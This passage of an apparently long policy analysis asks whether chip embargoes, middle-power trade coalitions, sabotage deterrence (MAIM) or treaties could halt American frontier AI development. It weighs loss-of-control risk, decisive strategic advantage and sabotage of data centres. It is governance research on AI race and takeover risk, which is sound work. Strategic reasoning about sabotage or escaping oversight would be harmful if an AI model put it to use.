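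A more serious problem is that the largest runs do not yet use all the chips available. With its nearly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, SpaceX's Colossus 2 could perform about 3.6 × 10^27 operations in 90 days, at the efficiency assumed earlier for Horinger. If the largest runs of 2025 took 10^26 operations and those of 2026 took five times as many, Colossus 2 could already handle a run about seven times larger. SpaceX could then keep enlarging its runs at the old rate for about 15 months without receiving any more chips. With that reserve, the hundredfold gain would take about 29 months, so the embargo would have delayed it by eight or nine months instead of 30.

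The reserve may be smaller. Colossus 2 would have little spare capacity if the largest run of 2026 took 2.5 × 10^27 operations, which is possible because some runs in 2025 went well past 10^26. But developers could link several sites, train for longer, or use chips that now serve customers. The United States had about 14 million H100-equivalents in May 2026, if its 72 percent share applied to the world total of 20 million. Companies would lose revenue by diverting chips from customers, so an embargo would put them under financial pressure long before it made training impossible.

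Chips also break. If 9 percent failed each year, 83 percent would still work after two years, so these failures would not turn the delay into a halt within that time.

### What Washington could do in return

American export law applies to some foreign machines because they contain American parts or their makers use American technology. In October 2023, the United States began restricting shipments of two older ASML models to China because they contained some American parts. Dutch members of parliament asked how this affected Dutch sovereignty, and ASML had trouble getting licences from both governments. About a year later, the Netherlands took over the licensing and adopted the American wording on lithography, as tportal's *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova* reports.

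Washington can use these rules to forbid a shipment but not to make a Dutch company send one. It could also withhold American parts, such as the light sources for EUV machines, which an ASML subsidiary makes in San Diego. Xataka notes that ASML would be in serious difficulty without American components, software and customers. But without the light sources, ASML could not build EUV machines for anyone, including the factories that supply Nvidia, so the sanction would hurt the Netherlands without getting the United States any more chips.

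A better American response would be to make the chips at home. TSMC's factory in Arizona produced its first wafer of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in October 2025, although those wafers still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. Intel also owns EUV machines. In an emergency, the government could order both companies to give AI chips priority over everything else. Domestic production would weaken an embargo by Taiwan alone, but it would help less against several suppliers acting together, because a factory in Arizona also needs Dutch servicing, Japanese chemicals and, in practice, Korean memory.

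The strongest way for the United States to retaliate would be to withdraw military support. Taiwan relies on American weapons, and perhaps American forces, to deter China. Japan and South Korea host tens of thousands of American troops, and the Netherlands belongs to NATO. Taiwan's government, which could restrict the chip supply most effectively, would therefore take the greatest risk by doing so. A Taiwanese embargo would also remove one of the main reasons the United States has to defend the island.

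On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace discussed how the United States might retaliate against a different plan, in which middle powers use ASML and Asian memory chipmakers as leverage to obtain chips for their own AI project. He thinks the United States might impose tariffs on unrelated goods or reduce intelligence cooperation, including on Ukraine. He says that no clever AI policy can deal with this, and that countries need more strategic power in general. He also doubts that Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom would join such a project at first, because they are still fairly content with their ties to Washington. An embargo meant to stop American AI would provoke the United States much more than a plan to obtain chips.

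Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) expects the United States to react even to a much milder effort by middle powers to become less dependent. Washington could attach conditions to sales of advanced chips, tighten cloud contracts, use security ties to discourage members, or impose tariffs on semiconductors under Section 232, a law on imports that threaten national security. Brookings recommends stockpiles and a wider range of suppliers to protect against this. It also argues that allies should never use their supply positions to apply pressure, since this would invite the confrontation they want to avoid.

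#### The Dutch quarrel over the MATCH Act

The Netherlands has recently shown that it will resist Washington over ASML by seeking to block the MATCH Act, a bill before Congress. The bill would give allies 150 days, or up to 240 in some cases, to match American controls on chipmaking equipment for China. If diplomacy failed and further delay would harm national security, the Commerce Department would have to restrict some foreign equipment itself. The bill also covers repairs and software updates for machines that Chinese companies already own, according to *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026). The bill's supporters hope to pass it as part of the annual defence bill.

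The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament, "We will not simply be told what to do," as Bakolia (2026) reports in *ASML Caught in US-China Chip Battle*. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise", and France and the EU's trade commissioner supported the Dutch objections. Global Times collects these statements in *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies' expense*. The newspaper belongs to the Chinese state and has an interest in quarrels among American allies, but it takes most of the statements from Reuters and Bloomberg.

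This is some evidence that European governments would support one another against American pressure. But the Dutch are defending ASML's freedom to sell. The company expects about 20 percent of its 2026 sales to come from China, so most of the other 80 percent comes from customers that a supply-chain pause might cut off. ASML and the Dutch legislators who now oppose Washington would probably oppose the pause for the same commercial reasons.

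#### Whether China would gain

If an embargo covered only the United States, Chinese developers could buy the chips that Americans no longer received, so suppliers would have to cut off both countries. China would still have Huawei, whose output Epoch AI expects to be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026. On the growth rates used above, this is about a million H100-equivalents a year. China has perhaps 2 million already, so even if Huawei doubled its output every year, China would need about four years to match the American stock of May 2026.

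An embargo on both countries would preserve the American lead in hardware for some years but not necessarily the lead in models. A single frontier project needs only a small part of a country's chips, and Chinese developers are just seven months behind, so they could overtake the Americans while the United States still leads in hardware. American officials would cite this risk as a reason to break the embargo, and they could make the same case to the Japanese and South Korean governments, which also fear China.

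#### What cost a supplier would accept

A supplier country has less to gain from an American victory than the United States has. Suppose it values a halt at 6 points, a controlled American superintelligence at 3, and a loss of control at 0. If the chance of losing control is 10 percent and the Americans are sure to finish first, letting them continue is worth 2.7 points to the supplier, which is 3.3 less than a halt. If an embargo has a one-in-three chance of producing a halt, the supplier should accept up to 1.1 points of harm from retaliation.

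Raising the chance of losing control to 50 percent increases that limit only to 1.5 points. Raising the chance of success to two in three doubles it to 2.2 points. On these numbers, evidence that other suppliers would join will do more than further warnings to persuade a government already worried about AI. But each supplier may wait for the others, and a president could offer a tariff exemption to the first to give way.

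### Pax Silica and the position of the suppliers

So far the supplier countries have worked with the United States. The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply of minerals, chips and energy for AI, mainly against Chinese pressure. The first countries to sign its non-binding declaration were the United States, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore, Israel and the United Kingdom, according to Tom's Hardware's *US secures Netherlands for Pax Silica alliance*. The group later grew to 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*.

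The Netherlands took part in Pax Silica from the start but did not sign until June 2026. The government expects membership to bring more finance for AI and more high-tech jobs (Government of the Netherlands, *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance*, 2026). ASML welcomed the decision (Computable, *Nederland sluit zich aan bij Pax Silica*, 2026). Sjoerdsma continued to oppose the MATCH Act, so joining did not mean accepting every American demand.

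Taiwan cooperates closely with the Pax Silica group but is not a full member. Early in 2026 it signed a separate statement with the United States on the Pax Silica Declaration, according to Reuters' *Taiwan must look to democracies, not China, for trade cooperation, president says* (2026). It attended the initiative's June summit as a non-signatory, as TechNews' *台出席矽盛世峰會，美國務院：台灣是 AI 革命要角* (2026) reports.

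On 15 November 2026, ten members signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom, Singapore, Australia, India, Qatar, Israel and the United Arab Emirates. In the declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints, they call the protection of sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure "a shared endeavor" and promise to work together against economic coercion and supply chain disruptions. An American government would certainly describe a chip embargo as both coercion and disruption. Japan and South Korea, which control the chemicals and most of the memory, have therefore agreed to the opposite policy.

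The Netherlands and Taiwan, the two places with the most control over the chip supply, did not sign in November, so neither has made this particular promise. This is weak evidence of independence, because the Dutch had joined the main declaration five months earlier and Taiwan's diplomatic status complicates anything it signs with other governments.

The promise is also vague. The signatories proposed five working groups but left open how they would carry out their commitments, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). The State Department has announced a $250 million fund for Pax Silica, but Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of it Congress had approved. A country could leave Pax Silica without breaking a treaty.

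Washington may try to make leaving harder. In August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter telling governments that membership is a commitment and that they cannot combine it with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was an AI organisation founded by China, but the wording would also cover a group of chip suppliers that wanted a halt. Reuters could not find out whether the department would send the letter.

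### Bargaining with the supply

Forethought thinks American companies will probably develop superintelligence, which could make the United States overwhelmingly rich and powerful. It advises the United Kingdom, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to help the United States compete with China, and to demand access to the best American models in return. If Washington refused, Forethought says, they should be willing to sell chips and equipment to China instead. Later they might ask for kill switches that would let them disable American data centres if Washington broke the deal. Forethought concedes that threatening to supply China is far outside what politicians would consider today.

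A halt is a secondary aim in this plan. It says the middle powers should first demand a pause if the United States seemed about to dominate everyone else, but Forethought thinks Washington might refuse because pausing would mean giving up a great deal if the risk of losing control is low. Threatening to supply China would also be a poor way to get a pause, since Chinese developers would use the chips to train their own models.

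Suppliers that wanted a halt would have to threaten to sell to neither country. This threat is less credible because they would lose sales instead of shifting them to the other country. They could reduce that loss by offering to resume deliveries to any country that accepted a limit on training. The MIRI draft similarly makes access to chips the reward for joining, and uses registers to track the chips. Such an offer would give American companies a reason to comply, because they need new chips to serve their customers as well as to train models. The suppliers could also add wider trade penalties, as the London AI company Conjecture proposes.

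If Washington rejected the offer, the embargo would probably delay frontier development by between eight months and two and a half years, measured by the hundredfold gain in the main example. PauseAI's claim that the whole industry would pause is therefore too strong, even for TSMC. A halt would follow only if the United States agreed to limit training on the chips it already has, and it would then depend on American compliance under pressure. Premise 3 holds to that extent, because suppliers can make continued development slower and more expensive but cannot shut down existing American data centres by withholding their goods.

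The longer chip suppliers wait to impose an embargo, the less leverage they will have. Forethought gives middle powers the same warning about demanding limits on American power. At 3.3-fold growth a year, the world's stock of AI compute doubles about every seven months. Suppliers that waited that long would face an American industry with about twice as many chips, and more of the new ones might be made in Arizona.

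## Pressure from other states: trade penalties and the threat of sabotage

An embargo on chips would leave every American data centre running, so states that wanted to stop the work there would need another form of pressure. They could use trade penalties to make continuing so expensive that Washington ordered a stop, or they could threaten to disable the projects. In late 2025, the London AI company Conjecture and the campaign group ControlAI published a plan for trade penalties, with military force as a last resort. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, had proposed threats of sabotage earlier that year. If either approach would work and other states would accept the consequences, premise 3 is false.

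### Why a race is bad for middle powers

Conjecture and ControlAI give their reasons in a companion paper, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, which assumes that AI will eventually automate most AI research. From then on, the best AI also improves fastest, so the leader's lead can only grow until the leader has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that no other state can resist it. They argue that the race can end in three ways: one superpower wins, its developers lose control of their systems, or a superpower that is falling behind attacks before the leader gains that advantage.

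A middle power has little chance of winning this race and cannot stop it alone. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could interrupt the supply of chips, but the superpowers would probably replace it within several years. France and the United Kingdom have nuclear weapons, but a nuclear threat against AI research would be unconvincing, because nobody could say exactly what would trigger a strike and there would be no milder step to take first.

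That leaves what the two groups call the "Vassal's Wager", in which a middle power allies itself with one superpower. The wager succeeds only if the superpower wins, keeps control of its AI and avoids a devastating war. If the chances of these are 60, 90 and 80 percent, all three happen 43 percent of the time. Even then, the ally could do nothing if the winner ignored its sovereignty. Forethought advises helping the United States in return for guarantees, to get better terms while Washington still needs allies.

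The case for resisting both superpowers depends on the leader's advantage continuing to grow. If followers continue to catch up within months, as Chinese developers have so far, middle powers face dependence on foreign technology rather than subjugation. Conjecture and ControlAI admit that the future is harder to predict if progress levels off before AI automates research, though even then they expect middle powers to lose diplomatic influence as foreign companies take over their economies. A government that expects this milder outcome has a reason to bargain with Washington but much less reason to risk an economic war.

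### What the coalition would do

The proposed treaty would take effect once its signatories have at least 20 percent of the world's GDP and 20 percent of its population. Until then they would not have to penalise anyone, so a government could show its willingness without immediately provoking a superpower. The treaty would include a verification system, and Conjecture and ControlAI suggest using the inspection articles of the MIRI draft for this.

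Once the treaty was in force, members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to countries that had not joined, and imports of AI services from them. If a country did dangerous research outside the verification system, members would tighten the export controls, then impose targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally cut off all economic ties. The treaty would state in advance which research triggers which penalty, so the offender would know what to expect. All members would act together, so the offender could not easily retaliate against just one.

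The treaty would treat the most dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, so in extreme cases members could claim a right of self-defence. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), its draft also acknowledges a right, as a last resort, to narrow cyber and military operations against facilities that develop superintelligence. But the United States and China would lead MIRI's coalition, while members of this treaty might have to act against both countries.

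Conjecture and ControlAI cite the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent for the trade restrictions. The convention limits its members' trade in certain chemicals with non-parties. By late 1996, enough countries had ratified it that it would take effect the following April even without the United States. American chemical companies stood to lose exports and lobbied for ratification, and the Senate consented five days before the convention took effect. However, the United States had helped to write the convention, President Clinton supported it, and nobody expected chemical weapons to bring the country large economic gains.

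#### How a superpower might change sides

As the coalition grows, staying outside it becomes more damaging. Conjecture and ControlAI expect that one superpower will eventually see that joining would hurt its rival more than racing would, and that the last holdout would then face the rest of the world alone.

In the model of the race used earlier, with a 10 percent risk of losing control, a race between the United States and China is worth 4.5 points to each, and a mutual halt is worth 6. Suppose the coalition can take 2 points from any superpower that races. If China stops and joins the coalition, it gets 6 points if the United States then halts too, and 0 if the United States keeps racing and wins. Staying in the race is worth 4.5 − 2 = 2.5 points to China, so it should join if it sees more than a 42 percent chance that the United States will follow. Without the coalition's penalties, it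 would need a 75 percent chance.

Washington would follow if the coalition and China together could lower its payoff by more than 3 points, which is what it would gain by racing alone instead of joining a mutual halt. At a 50 percent risk of losing control, China would need only an 8 percent chance that Washington would follow to halt first, because the race would be worth so little to China. The coalition therefore has to make one superpower willing to move first, rather than defeat one by itself.

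Economic pressure has changed American policy before. In October 2025, China announced broad controls on exports of rare earths, metals used in motors, electronics and weapons. Within weeks, the two governments reached a truce in which China suspended the new controls and the United States suspended a rule that extended its own export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. But China refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, and it won a far smaller concession than an end to frontier AI development.

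Conjecture and ControlAI concede that timing is critical. Diplomatic and economic pressure might be enough early on. But once a superpower believes superintelligence is within reach, it may accept enormous temporary losses for a chance of total victory, and even complete economic isolation might not stop it.

### Which countries could meet the threshold

The European Union and India would meet the threshold by themselves. By the International Monetary Fund's estimates for 2025, the EU has about 18 percent of world GDP and India about 3.5 percent, or between 21 and 22 percent together. They also have about 1.9 billion of the world's 8.2 billion people, or 23 percent. Adjusting GDP for price differences lowers the EU's share to about 14 percent and raises India's to more than 8 percent, so they still meet the threshold.

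Other groups find it harder, as the table shows. The percentages use the same GDP estimates and the United Nations' population figures.

| Group | Share of world GDP | Share of world population | Meets both thresholds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU and India | 21–22% | 23% | Yes |
| EU, UK, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia | 31% | 10% | No |
| The same seven with India | 34% | 27% | Yes |
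| The same seven with Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil | 35% | 22% | Yes |
| India, UK, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia | 16% | 22% | No |

The population rule makes India very hard to replace. Without India, the rich democracies would need all four of the most populous countries after India, China and the United States. The EU is almost as important for the GDP rule. India and Japan are the world's fourth- and fifth-largest economies, according to Taipei Times (2026), but each has less than a quarter of the EU's output. The EU's GDP and military spending both exceed China's at current prices, according to Asialink's *The promise of a middle-power alliance*.

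The EU and India would have some leverage. The Netherlands controls the export of ASML's chipmaking machines, and American AI companies want European and Indian customers. If these companies' sales outside China followed GDP, the EU and India would account for about a quarter. Losing a quarter of sales would hurt, but a company that tripled its sales every year would make up the loss in about three months. Trade sanctions on other goods would do more damage to both the United States and the countries that imposed them.

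The pair would lack Taiwan's chip factories, South Korea's memory chips and Japan's chemicals. Those three countries count for little under the 20 percent rules because together they have only about 6 percent of world GDP and 2 percent of world population. MIRI answers the objection that some countries would stay outside a halt by emphasising control of advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access rather than universal membership. A threshold based on the chip supply would be a better test of whether the coalition could slow American developers, while Conjecture and ControlAI's threshold better tests whether it could claim to speak for much of humanity and absorb retaliation.

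Getting countries to sign is also much harder than meeting the threshold on paper. The EU and India began negotiating a trade agreement in 2007 and did not conclude the talks until January 2026. The EU has a common trade policy, but its sanctions need the consent of all 27 member governments, so any one of them could block the treaty's higher penalties. India would also have to break the promise to oppose economic coercion that it made only months earlier in the San Francisco Declaration.

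### Whether the coalition would hold together

Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, praises the plan for stating honestly what it would take to stop the United States from outside, but thinks this also makes it impossible to sell. Members would have to commit everything to it, could not back out safely, and could each gain a great deal by defecting. Middle powers also differ too much politically to agree on such a mission.

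The United Arab Emirates became the first foreign partner in Stargate, the American data centre programme, and gained access to advanced models in return for giving up its hopes of full technological independence, according to Chatham House. An American president could offer similar terms to any coalition member willing to side with Washington, and the first to accept would probably get the best terms.

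The offer would be tempting because one member's staying may add little to the chance of a halt. The chip supplier considered earlier values a halt at 6 points, 3.3 more than continued American development. If its membership raises the chance of a halt by ten percentage points, staying in the coalition is worth only 0.33 points to it. It should leave if Washington offers anything better, even though the members together may have much to gain from a halt. If a member's departure would break up the coalition, that member has more reason to stay, but Washington also has more reason to raise its offer.

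Conjecture and ControlAI have two replies. The treaty could impose heavy penalties on defectors, which the first version does not include. And a government would be hard to bribe if it believed that, even at best, the race would end with a victorious United States absorbing its country. In the calculation, such a government values American superintelligence at 0, so it gains 6 points from a halt and 0.6 from membership. This nearly doubles the bribe needed to make it defect, but the bribe is still small. Penalties might be a stronger deterrent if the remaining members were willing to start a second trade war while already fighting the first.

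#### American retaliation

The treaty is designed to spread the cost of retaliation across all its members, but the United States can punish them one at a time. India and the EU, the two members whose loss would hurt the coalition most, have each recently faced American trade pressure alone. In August 2025 the United States raised its tariff on many Indian goods to 50 percent, half of it as a penalty for buying Russian oil. A month earlier, the EU had accepted a 15 percent tariff on most of its exports to the United States instead of using the countermeasures it had prepared.

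Europeans resisted more firmly when territory was at stake. In January 2026, Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries that opposed his plan to acquire Greenland, and he withdrew the threat within days. So European governments may stay united if they regard superintelligence as a threat to their sovereignty, though few have shown any sign of seeing it that way.

Washington could also act before the treaty took effect. Signatories would have no obligations until they reached the threshold, but their names would be public, and the coalition would not yet exist to protect them. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary of defense for policy, wrote in July that middle powers have no coherent basis for alignment, according to GMF's *An Emerging Middle Powers Alignment?* Colby has an interest in discouraging them, but the trade disputes of 2025 support his claim. The objection about retaliation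 therefore stands unless members become much more afraid of AI than they are now.

#### The reputation of AI safety advocates

Leicht also objects that promoting the plan would harm its advocates. Governments short of money and influence would distrust advisers who asked them to sacrifice national interests for a global mission. Americans would resent an attempt to regulate their economy without asking American voters, and opponents of domestic rules already dismiss those rules as "European-style". Leicht believes that publicity has also made foreign rules harder to use as indirect pressure on American companies. He would prefer advocates to help middle powers defend themselves against AI misuse and protect their economies.

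This is an argument about how campaigners should spend their time, and it could be right even if the coalition would work. Leicht acknowledged in January 2026 that the plan had not yet done this damage. Since then, American legislators have introduced their own bill to ban superintelligence and voters have become uneasy about the speed of AI development, so it is harder to present a halt as a foreign idea. An embargo or military threat by foreign governments would still be easy to present that way, and could make the bill less popular.

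In an interview introduced by Reed, Leicht proposes that allied democracies build their own frontier models, at a cost of about $500 billion over four years. That might give them more influence, but it would also add another developer that a halt would have to cover.

Leicht writes that middle powers with a strong position in the chip industry might try to stop American development if AI threatened them badly enough, even though it would be economically suicidal. He and the plan's supporters therefore disagree mainly about whether governments would become that desperate while their pressure could still work.

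### Whether AI research can count as an armed attack

The self-defence clause has a weak basis in international law. Article 51 of the United Nations Charter permits self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments also accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen, but usually only when the need to act is immediate and leaves no alternative. A company training a model in Tennessee is not using force against anyone, and the United States government may not intend to use force either.

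In 1981 Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor, arguing that Iraq would have used it to make nuclear weapons. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack as a violation of the UN Charter. The danger from the reactor was familiar, whereas experts disagree about whether superintelligence is possible soon and what it would do.

Members could not solve this problem by agreeing on a new definition among themselves. A treaty does not take away the rights of a non-party, and under Article 103 of the UN Charter, a state's obligations under the Charter override those under its other treaties. The Security Council could declare AI research a threat to peace and authorise action against it, but the United States and China could each veto that decision.

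Conjecture and ControlAI accept that they are departing from established custom and argue that AI justifies it. They reason that nuclear rivals can deter each other indefinitely, but the winner of an AI race might never face a rival again, so responding only after an actual attack would be too late. Hendrycks and Schmidt's circle similarly argues that custom can change, since keeping the peace by threatening mutual nuclear destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. That may explain how the law could change, but it does not make the attack lawful now, which would matter to a coalition that needed the support of neutral countries.

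The legal objection is much weaker against trade penalties. States are generally free to stop trading with one another unless a treaty forbids it, and world trade rules include exceptions for national security. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled against the United States for using force in Nicaragua, but did not find that the American trade embargo broke the customary rule against intervention.

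### Deterrence by sabotage

A powerful state may act without a coalition or a favourable legal opinion. *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that great powers will threaten to disable any foreign project that seems likely to give its owner total dominance. It was written by Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research group; Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Wang, who at the time headed Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. They call the resulting situation mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

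Any of the great powers could make the threat or be its target. The original paper is mainly about the United States and China, but Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that Russia may have a stronger motive for sabotage than China because it cannot compete in AI. Premise 3 depends on whether China or Russia could stop American projects. They would not need American consent, and their attacks, unlike a chip embargo, could reach existing data centres.

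Nuclear powers threaten to retaliate after an attack, while a state relying on MAIM would act before its rival finished a system. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare this approach to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The attacker does not need to survive a first strike or even admit responsibility, as long as the rival expects its project to fail.

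Hendrycks and Khoja argue that frontier AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage. Frontier data centres cost billions of dollars, and they are too large and produce too much heat for their owners to hide them easily or put them underground. Security at most AI laboratories is poor. Developers could protect themselves better, but this would take time and money they need to compete with one another, so the threat of sabotage might slow a race even if nobody carried it out.

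A state could also start with mild interference and escalate gradually, giving its rival a chance to stop before the two went to war. Hendrycks and Khoja recommend that governments discuss these steps in advance, open their projects to inspection and avoid building fortified data centres, which a rival might see as preparation for a bid for dominance.

#### What rivals would have to see

A government that threatens sabotage must know when to act. Hendrycks suggests acting when a rival has thousands of AI systems doing AI research without human help, because those systems might produce superintelligence. He expects this stage to last months and to be visible from outside.

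MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) calls the lack of a clear and observable limit the plan's main weakness. If automated research leads to superintelligence within weeks, a rival that waits for that research to begin has little time to detect it and respond. Automation also increases gradually. A laboratory might let AI do half of its research one year and most of it the next, without obviously crossing the line on any particular day. A model that is good at ordinary programming may also be good at AI research, and developers can improve it after training in ways they did not predict, while foreign spies would know even less than the developers.

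Inspections would help, but the reasoning behind them is circular. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept inspectors, but MIRI replies that a state cannot credibly threaten to respond to something it cannot see until the inspectors arrive. The state could threaten other targets until its rival let inspectors in, but MIRI considers blackmail on that scale unprecedented.

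Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence does not need an exact limit. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and nobody has shut down the American power grid. This is true, but everybody would notice if the grid went down, while a shift from 80 to 95 percent automation inside a laboratory could happen without any outsider noticing. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* similarly contrasts MAIM with nuclear deterrence, where an attack is a clear event to respond to.

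Early agreements against secrecy might make projects easier to observe. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests prohibiting data centres in bunkers or on submarines and tracking all AI chips, so that governments would have less reason to fear a hidden project. American developers are currently becoming harder to observe. Anthropic has postponed its next model partly to improve security. Better security makes foreign sabotage harder, but it also leaves foreign governments less certain what a laboratory is doing.

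#### Whether the threat would deter

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, identify a further problem. A country loses its AI project whether it halts the project itself or continues and suffers a successful attack, so it has a reason to continue in case the attack fails.

The model of the race makes the point precisely. If China halts, racing is worth 9 points to the United States and a mutual halt is worth 6. Let s be the chance that sabotage succeeds, and suppose success leaves the United States as well off as under a halt, except for some further damage d. Racing is then worth

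9(1 − s) + (6 − d)s.

This is less than 6 only if d is greater than 3(1 − s)/s. If d is zero, the United States does no better by halting, however reliable the sabotage is. The further damage has to exceed 3 points if the sabotage works half the time, and a third of a point if it works nine times out of ten.

The money wasted on the failed project and the cost of protecting it both count towards d. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that these costs would slow a determined rival even if they did not stop it, and might push it towards less dangerous methods. MIRI doubts that sabotage would be reliable enough. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of those it could have reached. AI chips are spread across many places and owners, and developers can restore a damaged model from an earlier copy. In the war games that MIRI describes,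 the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, but both continued to make progress, more slowly.

If sabotage is unreliable, the attacker has to threaten something worse, such as strikes on targets unrelated to AI. That increases d but also makes war more likely. Rehman and colleagues also warn that a government might attack too early because its intelligence was wrong. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without their plan. They are right that frightened governments might attack anyway, but a government that has publicly promised to attack will find it harder to do nothing when the evidence is unclear.

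History suggests that great powers are reluctant to make such attacks. When the United States was the only country with the bomb, it did not attack the Soviet nuclear programme. In 1964 it considered striking China's nuclear sites before the first Chinese test, but decided not to. Neither country could have retaliated with nuclear weapons at the time, whereas the United States now can.

Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it will take action that delays American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about 25 percent, which he describes as the chance that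 these threats and attacks slow AI development by six months or more. But on his own definitions, the first two figures already imply a 42 percent chance of a six-month delay, so the 25 percent is better understood as the chance that the United States also backs down. All three figures are personal judgements, and small changes to them matter. If each were 50 percent, the result would be 12.5 percent.

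#### A standoff or a halt

MAIM by itself produces a standoff. Developers in both countries can keep training larger models as long as neither government thinks the other is about to pull far ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja see it as a way to prevent a destabilising bid for superintelligence for some years, until governments have a more stable arrangement. Delaney describes the goal as a version in which the United States and China continue to improve their AI slowly and together.

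A standoff could turn into a halt if governments set an earlier trigger for sabotage. MIRI recommends limiting the production of advanced chips or large concentrations of computing power, because outsiders can observe these more easily than automated research. Any country that exceeded the limit would face sabotage, and the limit could be low enough to stop frontier development. But inspectors would probably have to check that both sides were complying, so Washington would have to let them in. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes the same uncertainty about whether states would accept the monitoring needed to verify restrictions of any kind. Delaney expects that a China worried enough to attack would also be willing to limit its own development, which would make an American concession easier. The halt would then depend on an agreement that Washington had accepted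 under pressure.

China could try to impose a halt without any agreement by disabling American data centres whenever developers rebuilt them. At the construction speeds given earlier, China might have to attack again every year or so, against better defences each time, and each attack could start a nuclear war. Premise 3 is false only if China would accept that risk. It might, but only if it feared American superintelligence more than war with the United States.

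Some American strategists would rather make a rival's lead less frightening. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop defences against AI-enabled weapons. They expressly do not seek to restrict the pace of AI. If these measures worked, China would have less reason to attack American data centres, and any sabotage it attempted would be less likely to succeed.

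## Treaties and market rules made without the United States

Embargoes and sabotage are meant to hurt the United States until it gives in. Governments have more often tried the milder approach of agreeing on rules among themselves and hoping that outsiders follow. A treaty can stigmatize a weapon or an industry even in countries that don't join. Laws about what foreign companies may sell can also affect those companies even when their own government objects to the laws. Premise 3 would be false if such rules could stop a training run in Tennessee.

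### Four treaties the United States never ratified

A group of charities began the campaign against anti-personnel mines in 1992. The usual forum for disarmament talks works by consensus, so any member can block a treaty. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, avoided the forum by inviting governments to return to Ottawa 14 months later and sign a ban. The United States joined the final negotiations but wanted an exception for Korea and the option of a nine-year delay. The other governments refused, and 122 countries signed the Mine Ban Convention in December 1997 without the United States.

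Since then the United States has mostly behaved like a member. It has hardly used these mines since the 1991 Gulf War, and it stopped making them in 1997. But it had banned their export in 1992, five years before the treaty, so the treaty does not fully explain its restraint. The treaty has influenced presidents who already sympathised with it, most clearly in 2014, when Barack Obama limited the mines' use to the Korean Peninsula and described this as a step towards the convention. Donald Trump lifted the limit in 2020 and Joe Biden restored it in 2022, but in 2024 Biden approved sending mines to Ukraine, which is a party to the ban.

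Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines, between December 2025 and February 2026 because they feared Russia, which never joined. A halt without the United States would face the same difficulty, since its members would give up frontier AI development while a powerful outsider remained free to continue it.

Opponents of nuclear weapons copied the Ottawa method. After three conferences on the humanitarian effects of nuclear war, the UN General Assembly voted in December 2016 to open negotiations. In July 2017, 122 countries adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in January 2021. The United States boycotted the talks, announced with Britain and France that it did not intend ever to join, and in 2020 urged countries that had ratified the treaty to withdraw.

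No country with nuclear weapons has joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and the treaty has had no visible effect on American nuclear policy. The American stockpile fell only 2 percent, from 3,822 warheads in September 2017 to 3,748 in September 2023. The Congressional Budget Office's ten-year estimate of spending on nuclear forces rose from $400 billion in 2017 to $946 billion in 2025, partly because of inflation.

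The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 set limits on greenhouse gases for rich countries only. The Senate had voted 95 to 0 that summer against any agreement that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy. Bill Clinton signed the protocol anyway but never sent it to the Senate, and George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. The protocol would have required American emissions to average 7 percent below their 1990 level from 2008 to 2012. In 2012 they were still slightly above the 1990 level, although they had fallen by more than a tenth since 2007. The recession and cheap natural gas, which replaced coal in power stations, explain most of the fall.

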